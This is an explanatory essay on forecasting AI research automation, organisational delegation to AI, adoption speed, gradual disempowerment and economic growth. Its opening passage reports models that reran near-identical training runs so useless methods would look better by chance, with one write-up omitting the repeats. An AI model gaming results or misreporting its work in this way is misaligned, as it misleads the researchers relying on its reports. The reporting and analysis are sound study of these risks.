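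GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's score would have been 35% without a correction for how much its method slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Sol's write-up did not mention its repeats. A researcher who relied on these write-ups would have wasted time on methods that did not work.

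Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method during training, did better but still did not fully solve the task. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method as well as finding it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

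The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the human authors rejected both. The agents proposed sensible ideas, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They left more than half of the AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems on one of the papers.

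These studies cover only three research problems. In the Kirgis study, the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's researchers had also argued publicly that AI will develop slowly, though they published the reviews so that others could check them. A larger concern is that developers have since released several stronger models. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The studies are good evidence that AI could not do original research alone in mid-2026, but weak evidence about whether it will be able to by the end of 2027.

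They do not contradict METR's finding at Anthropic. AI can make a company's research much faster by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed.

### What could slow progress down

A calculation known as Amdahl's law shows how much the remaining human work matters. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

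1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If AI does half of a project's work 100 times as fast, the project finishes about twice as fast, or 4.8 times as fast if AI does 80% of the work at that speed. METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore roughly consistent with AI having made about half of the research almost instant. Further gains would then have to come mainly from the other half, which probably includes the judgments that the agents in the Kirgis study made badly.

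*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay that accompanied the study, uses this law to argue that AI research may not explode even if agents overcome these weaknesses. The argument is strongest if new obstacles keep appearing. For example, few people thought about electricity for data centers until companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. According to Lorica, however, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Both may be right, since a company can speed up for a year and then run into a limit nobody had noticed.

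Chips and electricity limit how many AI systems can run at once. A company can copy a model in minutes, but new chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. Algorithms can improve without new hardware, so some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion to begin in software alone. But testing new algorithms also takes chips. If a company has 10,000 chips and each test of a training method needs 1,000 of them for a week, it can run ten tests a week, whether a hundred AI researchers or a hundred thousand are proposing them. More researchers would help only if they chose better tests or found ways to learn the same things from smaller ones, so research taste matters a great deal in the AI Futures Project's model.

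Checking the results takes time as well. If an expert needs two days to review an AI-written paper, a system that writes a thousand papers a week would need 400 experts reviewing full-time. AI reviewers could do some of this work. In the Kirgis study, they found many of the faults that the human authors later found. But they cannot fully replace people while models exaggerate their own results, as both models did in Epoch AI's test.

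Forecasters have the same difficulty measuring progress. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often stop being useful within two years, because models reach nearly full marks or have seen the questions in training. Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To time a year-long task, METR would have to pay a skilled person to work on it for a year, during which AI's time horizon would double three more times at the present pace.

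## Estimating how soon organizations will let AI decide

An AI system that could do a year of skilled work alone would still decide nothing until some organization let it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon overtake them, a prediction he has withdrawn. The magazine Prospect reports that since 2016 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly for radiology, and hired 55% more radiologists. Doctors there use the models for advice but still make the diagnosis themselves.

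### From advice to full delegation

A planning office that handles house extensions could use AI in several ways. For advice, an officer asks the system about flooding or similar past cases and then decides. With draft decisions, the system writes the decision and the reasons, and an officer reads and signs them. Under approval by exception, the system decides routine cases and passes unusual ones to an officer. Under full delegation it decides them all. Delegation therefore begins with approval by exception. The office has more to settle at each step:

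| Step | Reliability | Liability | Access to data | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | It helps more often than it misleads | The council, as before | Past decisions and maps | As before |
| Draft decision | Officers can spot its errors in the time they have | The council, which may have a claim against the supplier | The whole file, including neighbours' objections | Applicants need to know that software wrote the draft |
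| Approval by exception | It recognizes the cases it may get wrong | Somebody must pay for errors in files no officer read | Up-to-date records from other agencies | A person must be able to reopen a case |
| Full delegation | Even its rare errors are tolerable | Council, supplier and insurer agree their shares beforehand | Permission to change official records | A person needs the time and power to overrule it |

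A person can sign a decision that software effectively made. The European Union's Court of Justice addressed this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. EU law restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA said it only calculated scores while the banks decided. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. For a forecaster, how often officers change AI drafts is better evidence of who decides than whose signature is on the final version.

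An accurate system may still be unsuitable for approval by exception. Suppose a system is 95% accurate, so it gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and it passes 200 to officers, who correct every mistake they see. If it is good at flagging difficult cases, 40 of the 50 errors might be among those 200, and ten would go out unread. If it picked the 200 at random, about 40 errors would go out. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors have proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

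An office also can't rely on its staff's impressions of how much AI helps. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Both trials used models that are now old, so they are little evidence of what AI can do today, but people may still misjudge how much it helps them.

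Ruling out rare errors takes many cases. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 decisions, an office needs about 3,000 decisions in a row without a serious error. A council that decides 500 applications a year would need six years to reach that number, while ten such councils that pooled their results would need about seven months. Testing on old files is quicker, but the office has to assume that the old decisions were right.

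Liability is harder to settle when the supplier can copy or change the system at any time. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses the "A-corp", a type of company for AI agents that would have human owners and its own assets, so an injured customer would have a company to sue. One objection is that A-corps would speed up the transfer of economic power to AI. The paper replies that the returns from automation will go somewhere with or without A-corps.

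### Decisions that organizations have already handed over

Financial firms delegated decisions to software long before language models existed. Trading software places orders faster than anyone could approve them, so people set limits in advance and watch the totals. But in 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the firm lost over $460 million.

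AI now decides many individual loan applications. Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers for banks, reported in 2025 that it processed more than 90% of its loans with no human involvement on its side. The banks still set the rules for which loans they will fund.

In hiring, it is often unclear who made the decision. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday after more than a hundred rejections, one of which arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let claims of age discrimination go forward on behalf of other applicants too. Workday says that employers make the decisions. The court had not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated, but Workday could be held liable for what it describes as advice.

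Organizations that resolve disputes have been more cautious. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. It drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. German public agencies may fully automate a decision only where a law permits it and officials have no discretion. They could automate a standard tax assessment, for example, but not a judgment about whether a building extension spoils the look of a street.

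In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an assistant on the government's website that helped people obtain documents, as a "minister" for public procurement. Giving Diella real power to award contracts would have been delegation on a scale no other government had tried. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, and he said tenders would move to the system step by step. A month later he announced 83 more assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, to advise them by taking notes and suggesting replies. A contract that Diella awarded without an official's approval would be much better evidence of delegation than the title.

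Individual cases cannot show how common delegation is, and most of these date from 2025 or earlier. They do suggest that delegation comes earlier in lending than in courts. A lender handles thousands of similar loans, can measure the losses from its mistakes and bears them itself. A court has fewer comparable cases, and its mistakes harm other people.

### Why adoption may take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. Their framework, first published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides a technology's progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users learn to work with it, perhaps by making simple apps. Finally, organizations restructure and legislatures change laws to suit it. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better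 model does little to speed up the later ones.

Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first many owners replaced only the engine with an electric motor, which hardly raised productivity. Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarizes the economic historian Paul David's explanation that the gains came when every machine got its own small motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

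David's 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, puts electric motors at less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and at about half some twenty years later. Productivity rose strongly in the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve:

share of users = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the year, *m* is the year when half have adopted, and *k* sets the speed. If adoption goes from 5% to 50% in twenty years, *k* is about 0.15, and going from 10% to 90% takes thirty years. If a tenth of English councils delegated decisions on house extensions to AI in 2030, nine-tenths would do so by 2060. At five times the speed, they would get there in 2036. The two sides disagree about *k*, and the curve doesn't help in choosing it beforehand, though it is easy to fit afterwards.

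Other technologies also took time. An article published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam brought its gains in Britain only after 1830, because at first few industries used it and they had to move workers into factories. But these are selected examples. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good precedent but would give others equal weight, including the productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technology.

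In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, stressing that people who have access to a product may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users within two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

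These figures are more than a year old, and usage can change quickly. Obstacles outside the technology may last longer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI mostly speeds up steps that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside limits keep the slowest steps slow. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In law, AI may help both sides write more, so each has to read more and neither benefits.

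Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have revised their thesis in 2026, and they plan to publish a book on it in 2027. They acknowledge that the thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research is therefore relevant, although faster AI research does not by itself make hospitals or courts adopt AI.

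### Why adoption may be much faster

A supplier can update a council's planning software overnight, whereas electrification required new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies now release new capabilities to everyone at once. They think this speeds up adoption only slightly, but that adoption feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use the latest feature.

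Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of the fast view, in which very capable systems remove the obstacles to their own deployment. Such a system might write the code that connects an old land register to the permit database, test itself on ten years of decisions over a weekend, and teach the staff to use it. Past technologies could not help with their own deployment in this way; a motor, for example, could not redesign the factory.

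So far there is little direct evidence of AI installing itself in organizations. In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. If the fast view is right, suppliers should need fewer of these engineers per customer each year, which anyone with the staffing figures could check.

Competition gives firms a reason to remove people from decisions. If AI doubles the amount of code that programmers write, the colleagues who check it become the bottleneck, and a firm that lets AI approve routine changes can release software sooner than its rivals. The human step that slows AI down becomes the most profitable one to automate. Hadfield and Koh point out that delegating to AI can also help in bargaining. Negotiators who are less desperate for a deal than the person they represent can often get better terms, and people can give an AI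 agent almost any preferences. An agent that had to ask that person before each offer would lose some of this advantage. If everyone chose stubborn agents, however, deals that would have helped both sides could fail.

*AI is not normal technology* questions the inference from history. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start is consistent with both views, because S-shaped and explosive growth look alike in their first years.

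The disagreement is easier to judge one obstacle at a time. Suppose AI can already decide house extensions well enough. A council might still need one year to connect its data, two to test the system, two to agree on insurance and three to get a law on appeals. These times are invented, but they show what matters:

| | One after another | All at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Without help from AI | 8 years | 3 years |
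| AI cuts data and testing to a month each | Just over 5 years | 3 years |

AI can save a lot of time on data and testing. It can do much less to speed up a law on appeals against AI decisions, because legislators have to agree on it. A shop that lets AI set its prices needs no such law and could make the change within months. Predictions of fast adoption are therefore more convincing for pricing, advertising and software, and predictions of slow adoption are more convincing for courts, benefits and building permits. A single date for when organizations will let AI decide would obscure differences of many years between these areas.

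### Losing influence without a handover

So far, delegation has been an organization's choice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society through many such choices, even if nobody chose that result. Firms, states and culture now serve people because people influence them directly, by voting and deciding what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without the work, taxes, soldiers and ideas that people supply.

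AI weakens the second reason as it takes over people's work. A shipping company might replace its dispatchers with AI because its competitors have done so. A strike by dispatchers would then no longer stop its ships, and the company would have less reason to care what they want. As other firms follow, wages make up less of the economy, so businesses have less to gain from serving people who live on wages. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on ordinary taxpayers. If machines also do the policing, fewer officers are in a position where they might refuse an order. And if AI systems produce most articles, songs and conversation, people have less say in what the next generation learns.

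Each loss makes the others more likely. Companies that profit from AI can fund lobbying for rules that favor more automation, and a culture full of AI output may come to regard this as normal. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of the paper, explained the political part in an interview with Robert Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Where a system already rewards something people do not want, such as outrage that keeps them watching, AI may pursue it more effectively. All of this could happen even if every manager and minister made a reasonable choice.

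Elections, boards and courts could survive this process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. A planning committee might keep its legal right to overrule the AI system long after its last experienced officer retired. It could still regain control by training new officers, unless the council could no longer afford the training or other agencies' systems no longer accepted human decisions.

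*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people who lose their wages could still have income from owning shares in the companies that use AI. This would protect people who own a lot of shares. Others would need the government to tax and redistribute the profits, and the government might no longer have a reason to listen to them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that slow change gives people time to understand the problem and use AI to solve it. This is a good reason to expect some correction, since people notice when they lose their jobs. But influence is hard to measure, and people may lose most of it before the harm is obvious. The essay adds that refusing to hand control to AI could be a grave mistake if the AI reliably acts on human interests. If an aligned system would prevent wars that human governments start, keeping people in charge would let those wars happen.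 Kulveit and colleagues would still want to know who could correct the system if its aims drifted.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the more basic objection that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the resistance it would provoke. People act on what they expect. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail, for example, may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could likewise bring strikes, bans or a new political party well before AI could do most jobs. Change might then stop, reverse or differ greatly between countries. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity".

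This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as the default outcome, but it does not make the outcome impossible. Jedlička uses historical comparisons to show what could happen, but does not estimate how likely effective resistance is. People can also resist only the changes they notice, and while a robot judge would cause protests, few customers would know that software had started to set the price of their petrol.

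People's influence may shrink before organizations formally delegate decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone. If such a team works faster, it could win business even if its output reflects the assistant's values more than the person's, and a person would still have formally approved everything.

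A planning office could record how often its officers change the AI system's drafts. If the share they changed fell from 30% to 1% in three years, either the drafts had improved or the officers had stopped reading them. Managers could find out which by inserting a few drafts with deliberate mistakes and counting how many the officers signed uncorrected.

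## Estimating the effect on economic growth

If organizations give more work to AI and it does that work better or at lower cost, the economy should produce more. Economists usually measure production by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth suits forecasters because statisticians publish it every quarter and it has been so steady in the past. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026) reports that US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity and computers. The paper is the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Several years of growth at 10% would therefore be strong evidence that AI had removed a limit that earlier inventions left in place.

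GDP is an incomplete measure of AI's effects, however. If a family writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, GDP is $500 lower, though the family still has its will. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that the statistics can err in either direction, because they count the huge spending on AI infrastructure immediately but may miss the productivity it later brings to other firms. GDP also doesn't show whether people or AI systems make the decisions. An economy could grow by 10% a year while people approve every important decision, or by 2% while AI makes most of them.

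### Levels before growth rates

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the yearly rate. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect most people to arrive at much lower growth rates this way. An economy that becomes *M* times as large in *n* years grows by *M*<sup>1/*n*</sup> − 1 a year:

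| Yearly growth | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of only 4.7% a year. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to rise to 6.1% a year for the next ten to double income on time.

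### How machines could make growth explode

In textbook models, a country that adds machines but not workers gets less from each additional machine, just as a warehouse with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh forklift. A common formula for output is *K*<sup>0.4</sup> × *L*<sup>0.6</sup>, where *K* is capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and *L* is labor. Under this formula, doubling capital while labor stays fixed raises output by only 32%.

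If machines can do the drivers' work too, doubling the machines doubles output. The extra output pays for more machines, and diminishing returns no longer slow the process down. Growth is then

share of output reinvested × output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

The US economy has about $3.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, according to the Anthropic working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). If owners reinvest 25% of output and 5% of the capital wears out each year, growth at that ratio would be 0.25 / 3.5 − 0.05, or about 2.1%, an ordinary rate. If each dollar of capital instead produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 20%. Replacing labor with machines keeps growth from fading, but growth becomes explosive only if the machines also produce far more per dollar invested in them.

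Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI add that a larger workforce of AI systems would include more inventors. Everyone can use an invention, so doubling both the machines and the AI workers could more than double output. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's. Even if they are right, such growth may still be unlikely.

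In a later model, presented in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, yearly economic growth can pass 20% when AI has automated just 30% of useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of them. Epoch AI was surprised by how easily the model produced such growth and considers its default near-term results implausible. The model may well understate how much the remaining human work slows everything else.

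### Why bottlenecks hold growth back

A simple formula shows how large that effect could be. Let output be

*Y* = 1 / (0.5 / *A* + 0.5 / *H*)

where *A* is automated work, *H* is human work, and both start at 1. In house building, *A* might be the drawings, orders and permit applications, and *H* the bricklaying. If AI raises *A* to 10 while *H* stays at 1, output rises from 1 to 1.82. Raising *A* to 100 brings output to 1.98, and no increase in *A* takes it above 2. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole economy instead of a research project.

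The limit rises if people do less than half of the work. If they do only a tenth, raising *A* to 10 makes output 5.3 times as large, and the limit is 10. There is no limit if they do none of it. Workers may also move to the bottleneck. If everyone who used to prepare drawings could learn to lay bricks, *H* would double, and output could approach 4.

The formula assumes that the two kinds of work are poor substitutes, since extra drawings do not make up for missing bricklayers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 here. If human work becomes 10% more expensive relative to automated work, firms reduce their use of it relative to automated work by only about 5%. Output looks very different at higher elasticities:

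| Elasticity | Output when *A* = 10 | Output when *A* = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | None |

Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, but they note that published estimates fall both above and below 1. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the limit exists only if the true value is below 1.

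Spending also moves towards the bottleneck. When *A* is 10 in the formula, 91% of all spending goes to the human half. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) connects this to the economist William Baumol's observation that farming became so productive that its share of GDP fell, while services that are hard to speed up took a larger share. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

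Economists who stress bottlenecks disagree about how much work the bottlenecks affect. Daron Acemoglu thinks AI will quickly learn tasks with clear success criteria but will struggle with diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. He therefore estimates that AI can affect only about 5% of output. If AI produced that 5% at no cost, the formula would give a one-time gain of about 5%.

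Jones expects a larger effect, but over decades. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Jones became an employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, but he had finished the article before the company approached him. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) supports this view with US data. For any given task, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers, so automation helps growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines that improve faster.

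An essay on their work, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their estimate that AI will make output only 4% higher by 2040. It objects that they fitted the model to more than forty years of data, which gives little weight to what people have learned about AI in the last few years. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself.

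Bottlenecks are a better argument against lasting explosive growth than against a short burst. If output rose by 82% over five years, growth would average almost 13% a year before it faded.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Moll and Imas were responding to forecasts of very rapid growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could raise growth to about 10% to 15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Amodei and Douglas know what Anthropic is developing, but the company also benefits when investors believe such forecasts.

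Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, and they show that a modified version of the standard undergraduate growth model can produce explosive economic growth. But they argue that such growth requires five assumptions to hold at the same time, which probably won't happen.

- **Fast automation across the whole economy.** Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", and slow adoption by hospitals, courts and councils would be enough to break this assumption.
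- **Continued high spending on what AI automates.** Once AI makes contracts almost free, people spend little on them, and making them cheaper still adds little to GDP. Spending moves to messy jobs such as repairing old houses, to services people want from another person, and to things that need scarce physical inputs such as land.
- **Buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest.** If workers lose their wages, firms may see too few customers to justify new factories.
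- **No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** An attack that shut down banks or power stations could cancel out a year of gains.
- **Explosive technological progress because AI automates research.** Faster research may not translate into faster production if new products still need trials, factories and permits.

The third assumption is probably the most disputed. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier post on the same site, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that mass production must decline after full automation because workers and customers are the same people. But the income workers lose goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes. Investment is high at the moment, with the largest technology companies planning to spend around $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to the Kent Clark Center's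 *AI and Growth*.

For the next 10 to 15 years, Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely and 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. They say this is not a forecast, given the enormous uncertainty, and they make no claim about 2080. They suggest that people in AI companies may expect more growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, reason from what they want to be true, or find the mathematics of growth seductive.

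Moll, but not Imas, has bet against explosive growth. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US GDP per person rises at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession does not count. Two parallel bets between other people bring the total stakes to $240,000 against explosive growth and $60,000 on it.

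Four-to-one odds imply a 20% chance of such growth. The bet makes sense for Moll if he thinks the chance is below 20%, so taking it does not commit him to calling such growth "extremely unlikely". The bet's growth threshold is also higher than the argument's. If the economy grew by 12% a year until 2033, Moll would win the bet even though he and Imas had been wrong about double-digit growth.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

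The working paper by Korinek and colleagues contains three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describe some of the assumptions in plainer terms.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does by 2030 | 4% of all tasks | Can do half of knowledge work, mostly alone, but performs only 12% of all tasks | Beats people at nearly all knowledge work and performs almost half of it |
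| GDP growth | Less than half a point above normal | About twice the normal rate | 15% a year |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Workers | Unemployment 0.1 points higher | Knowledge workers' wages stall and other wages rise | Nearly one in five knowledge workers unemployed |

The calculation behind the substantial scenario starts with four numbers. Labor receives 60% of national income. AI affects 30% of the tasks workers do, firms use it for 40% of the cases within those tasks, and each such case becomes about 36% cheaper, which is 0.45 on the logarithmic scale the model uses. The gain in what the economy gets from the same labor and capital is roughly

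0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. Most of the remaining growth comes from the extra computers and other capital that firms install to do the automated work. Halving any one of the four numbers halves the 3%, so an AI that can do twice as much adds nothing if firms use it half as often.

In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Knowledge workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, while electricians, builders and others whose work AI can't do earn 34% more because their work has become the bottleneck. Even this scenario might not win MacAskill the bet, which counts output per person. If the population grew by a third of a percent, GDP growth of 15% would be about 14.6% per person.

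Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their model leaves out collapses in customer demand, catastrophes and financial crises, so several of Moll and Imas's worries cannot arise in it. It also leaves out rapid progress in robots, which could raise growth, so it stops at 2030. The extreme scenario therefore helps show what 15% growth would require, but gives no reason to expect it.

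The company also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will help. With the median answers as inputs, the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario, so the public's expectations are nearer to Moll and Imas's baseline than to Amodei's.

### If AI automates research

Anton Korinek, the paper's lead author, is a professor at the University of Virginia and heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports a much bolder argument from his latest research, which finds that fully automating AI research could bring "a really significant growth explosion" within as little as three years through recursive self-improvement.

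In the Anthropic model, by contrast, AI hardly affects growth through research. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so an economy that is 5% larger spends 5% more on research, and the stock of ideas grows by at most 1.05% a year instead of 1%. These small additions take decades to accumulate, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

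The two results differ because they assume different things about what research needs. In the Anthropic model, physical tasks remain a bottleneck in research, and some of the feedback between research and automation is omitted, so Korinek and colleagues say its research effect is probably a lower bound. The bolder result assumes no human bottleneck remains. METR, working at Anthropic, found faster research in October 2026 but not full automation, so the condition for an explosion had not yet been met.

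The extreme scenario also weakens part of Moll and Imas's case. Growth reaches 15% in that scenario with almost no help from research, so a year or two of double-digit growth doesn't require their fifth assumption. That assumption matters more for sustaining such growth after firms have automated the work that AI can already do.

### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to Anton Shenk (2026) in AI Frontiers. In the central case of *The economic impact of AI*, by the consultancy Oxford Economics, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5% over ten years, or roughly a third of a percent a year. The economist Gad Levanon expects total growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth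 Outlook* (2026).

At the high end, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists simulations by Korinek and Suh in which growth reaches about 18% a year. These simulations assume that AI automates all work within 20 years.

Investment data imply a figure in between. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, calculate that current spending on AI makes sense if investors expect long-term growth of about 7%, with a large risk of disappointment. One of them works at the investment firm Point72. Spending is better evidence of belief than an interview because the companies are committing real money, but they could all be making the same mistake.

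The newest broad survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, included other groups as well as economists. About 80% of each group expected the world to still be broadly similar to today's at the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That fits the modest scenario much better than the extreme one. The $44 trillion in the headline comes from Jack Clark of Anthropic and depends on conditions resembling a technological singularity.

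Economists and people in AI companies have continued to disagree about AI's effect on growth, even when they had incentives to agree. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that this may be because they held different beliefs before they looked at AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady 2% growth needs a great deal of evidence to expect 15%, while a person who first imagines a machine that can do any job sees no reason for the old rate to continue.

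AI's effect on growth will not be clear from GDP figures soon. US growth in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.2%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026), and Korinek says AI is not yet visible in such figures. In Anthropic's model, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios that it will become clear over the next year or two how fast AI's abilities grow, how quickly firms adopt it and how much it raises productivity in the firms that do. Until then, a forecaster would learn more from measuring how many contracts lawyers review with AI, and how much time that saves them, than from the quarterly growth figures.

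## Estimating how fast laws, agencies and customs can change

Hospitals, courts and councils that adapt slowly limit AI's effect on growth, and a legislature that acts slowly leaves AI companies without rules. People who make either point often call institutions slow without saying how slow, but a forecaster needs a number, such as the months between the start of a problem and a law that deals with it.

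### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn tried to measure this kind of delay in *Social Change* (1922). "Cultural lag" was his term for the time between a change in material conditions, such as the spread of machinery, and the change in laws and customs it calls for. His main example was workplace injuries. When most people worked on farms or in small workshops, accidents were few, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Railways and factories made accidents common, but employers could avoid paying if the worker had accepted the risk or been careless, or if a fellow worker had caused the accident.

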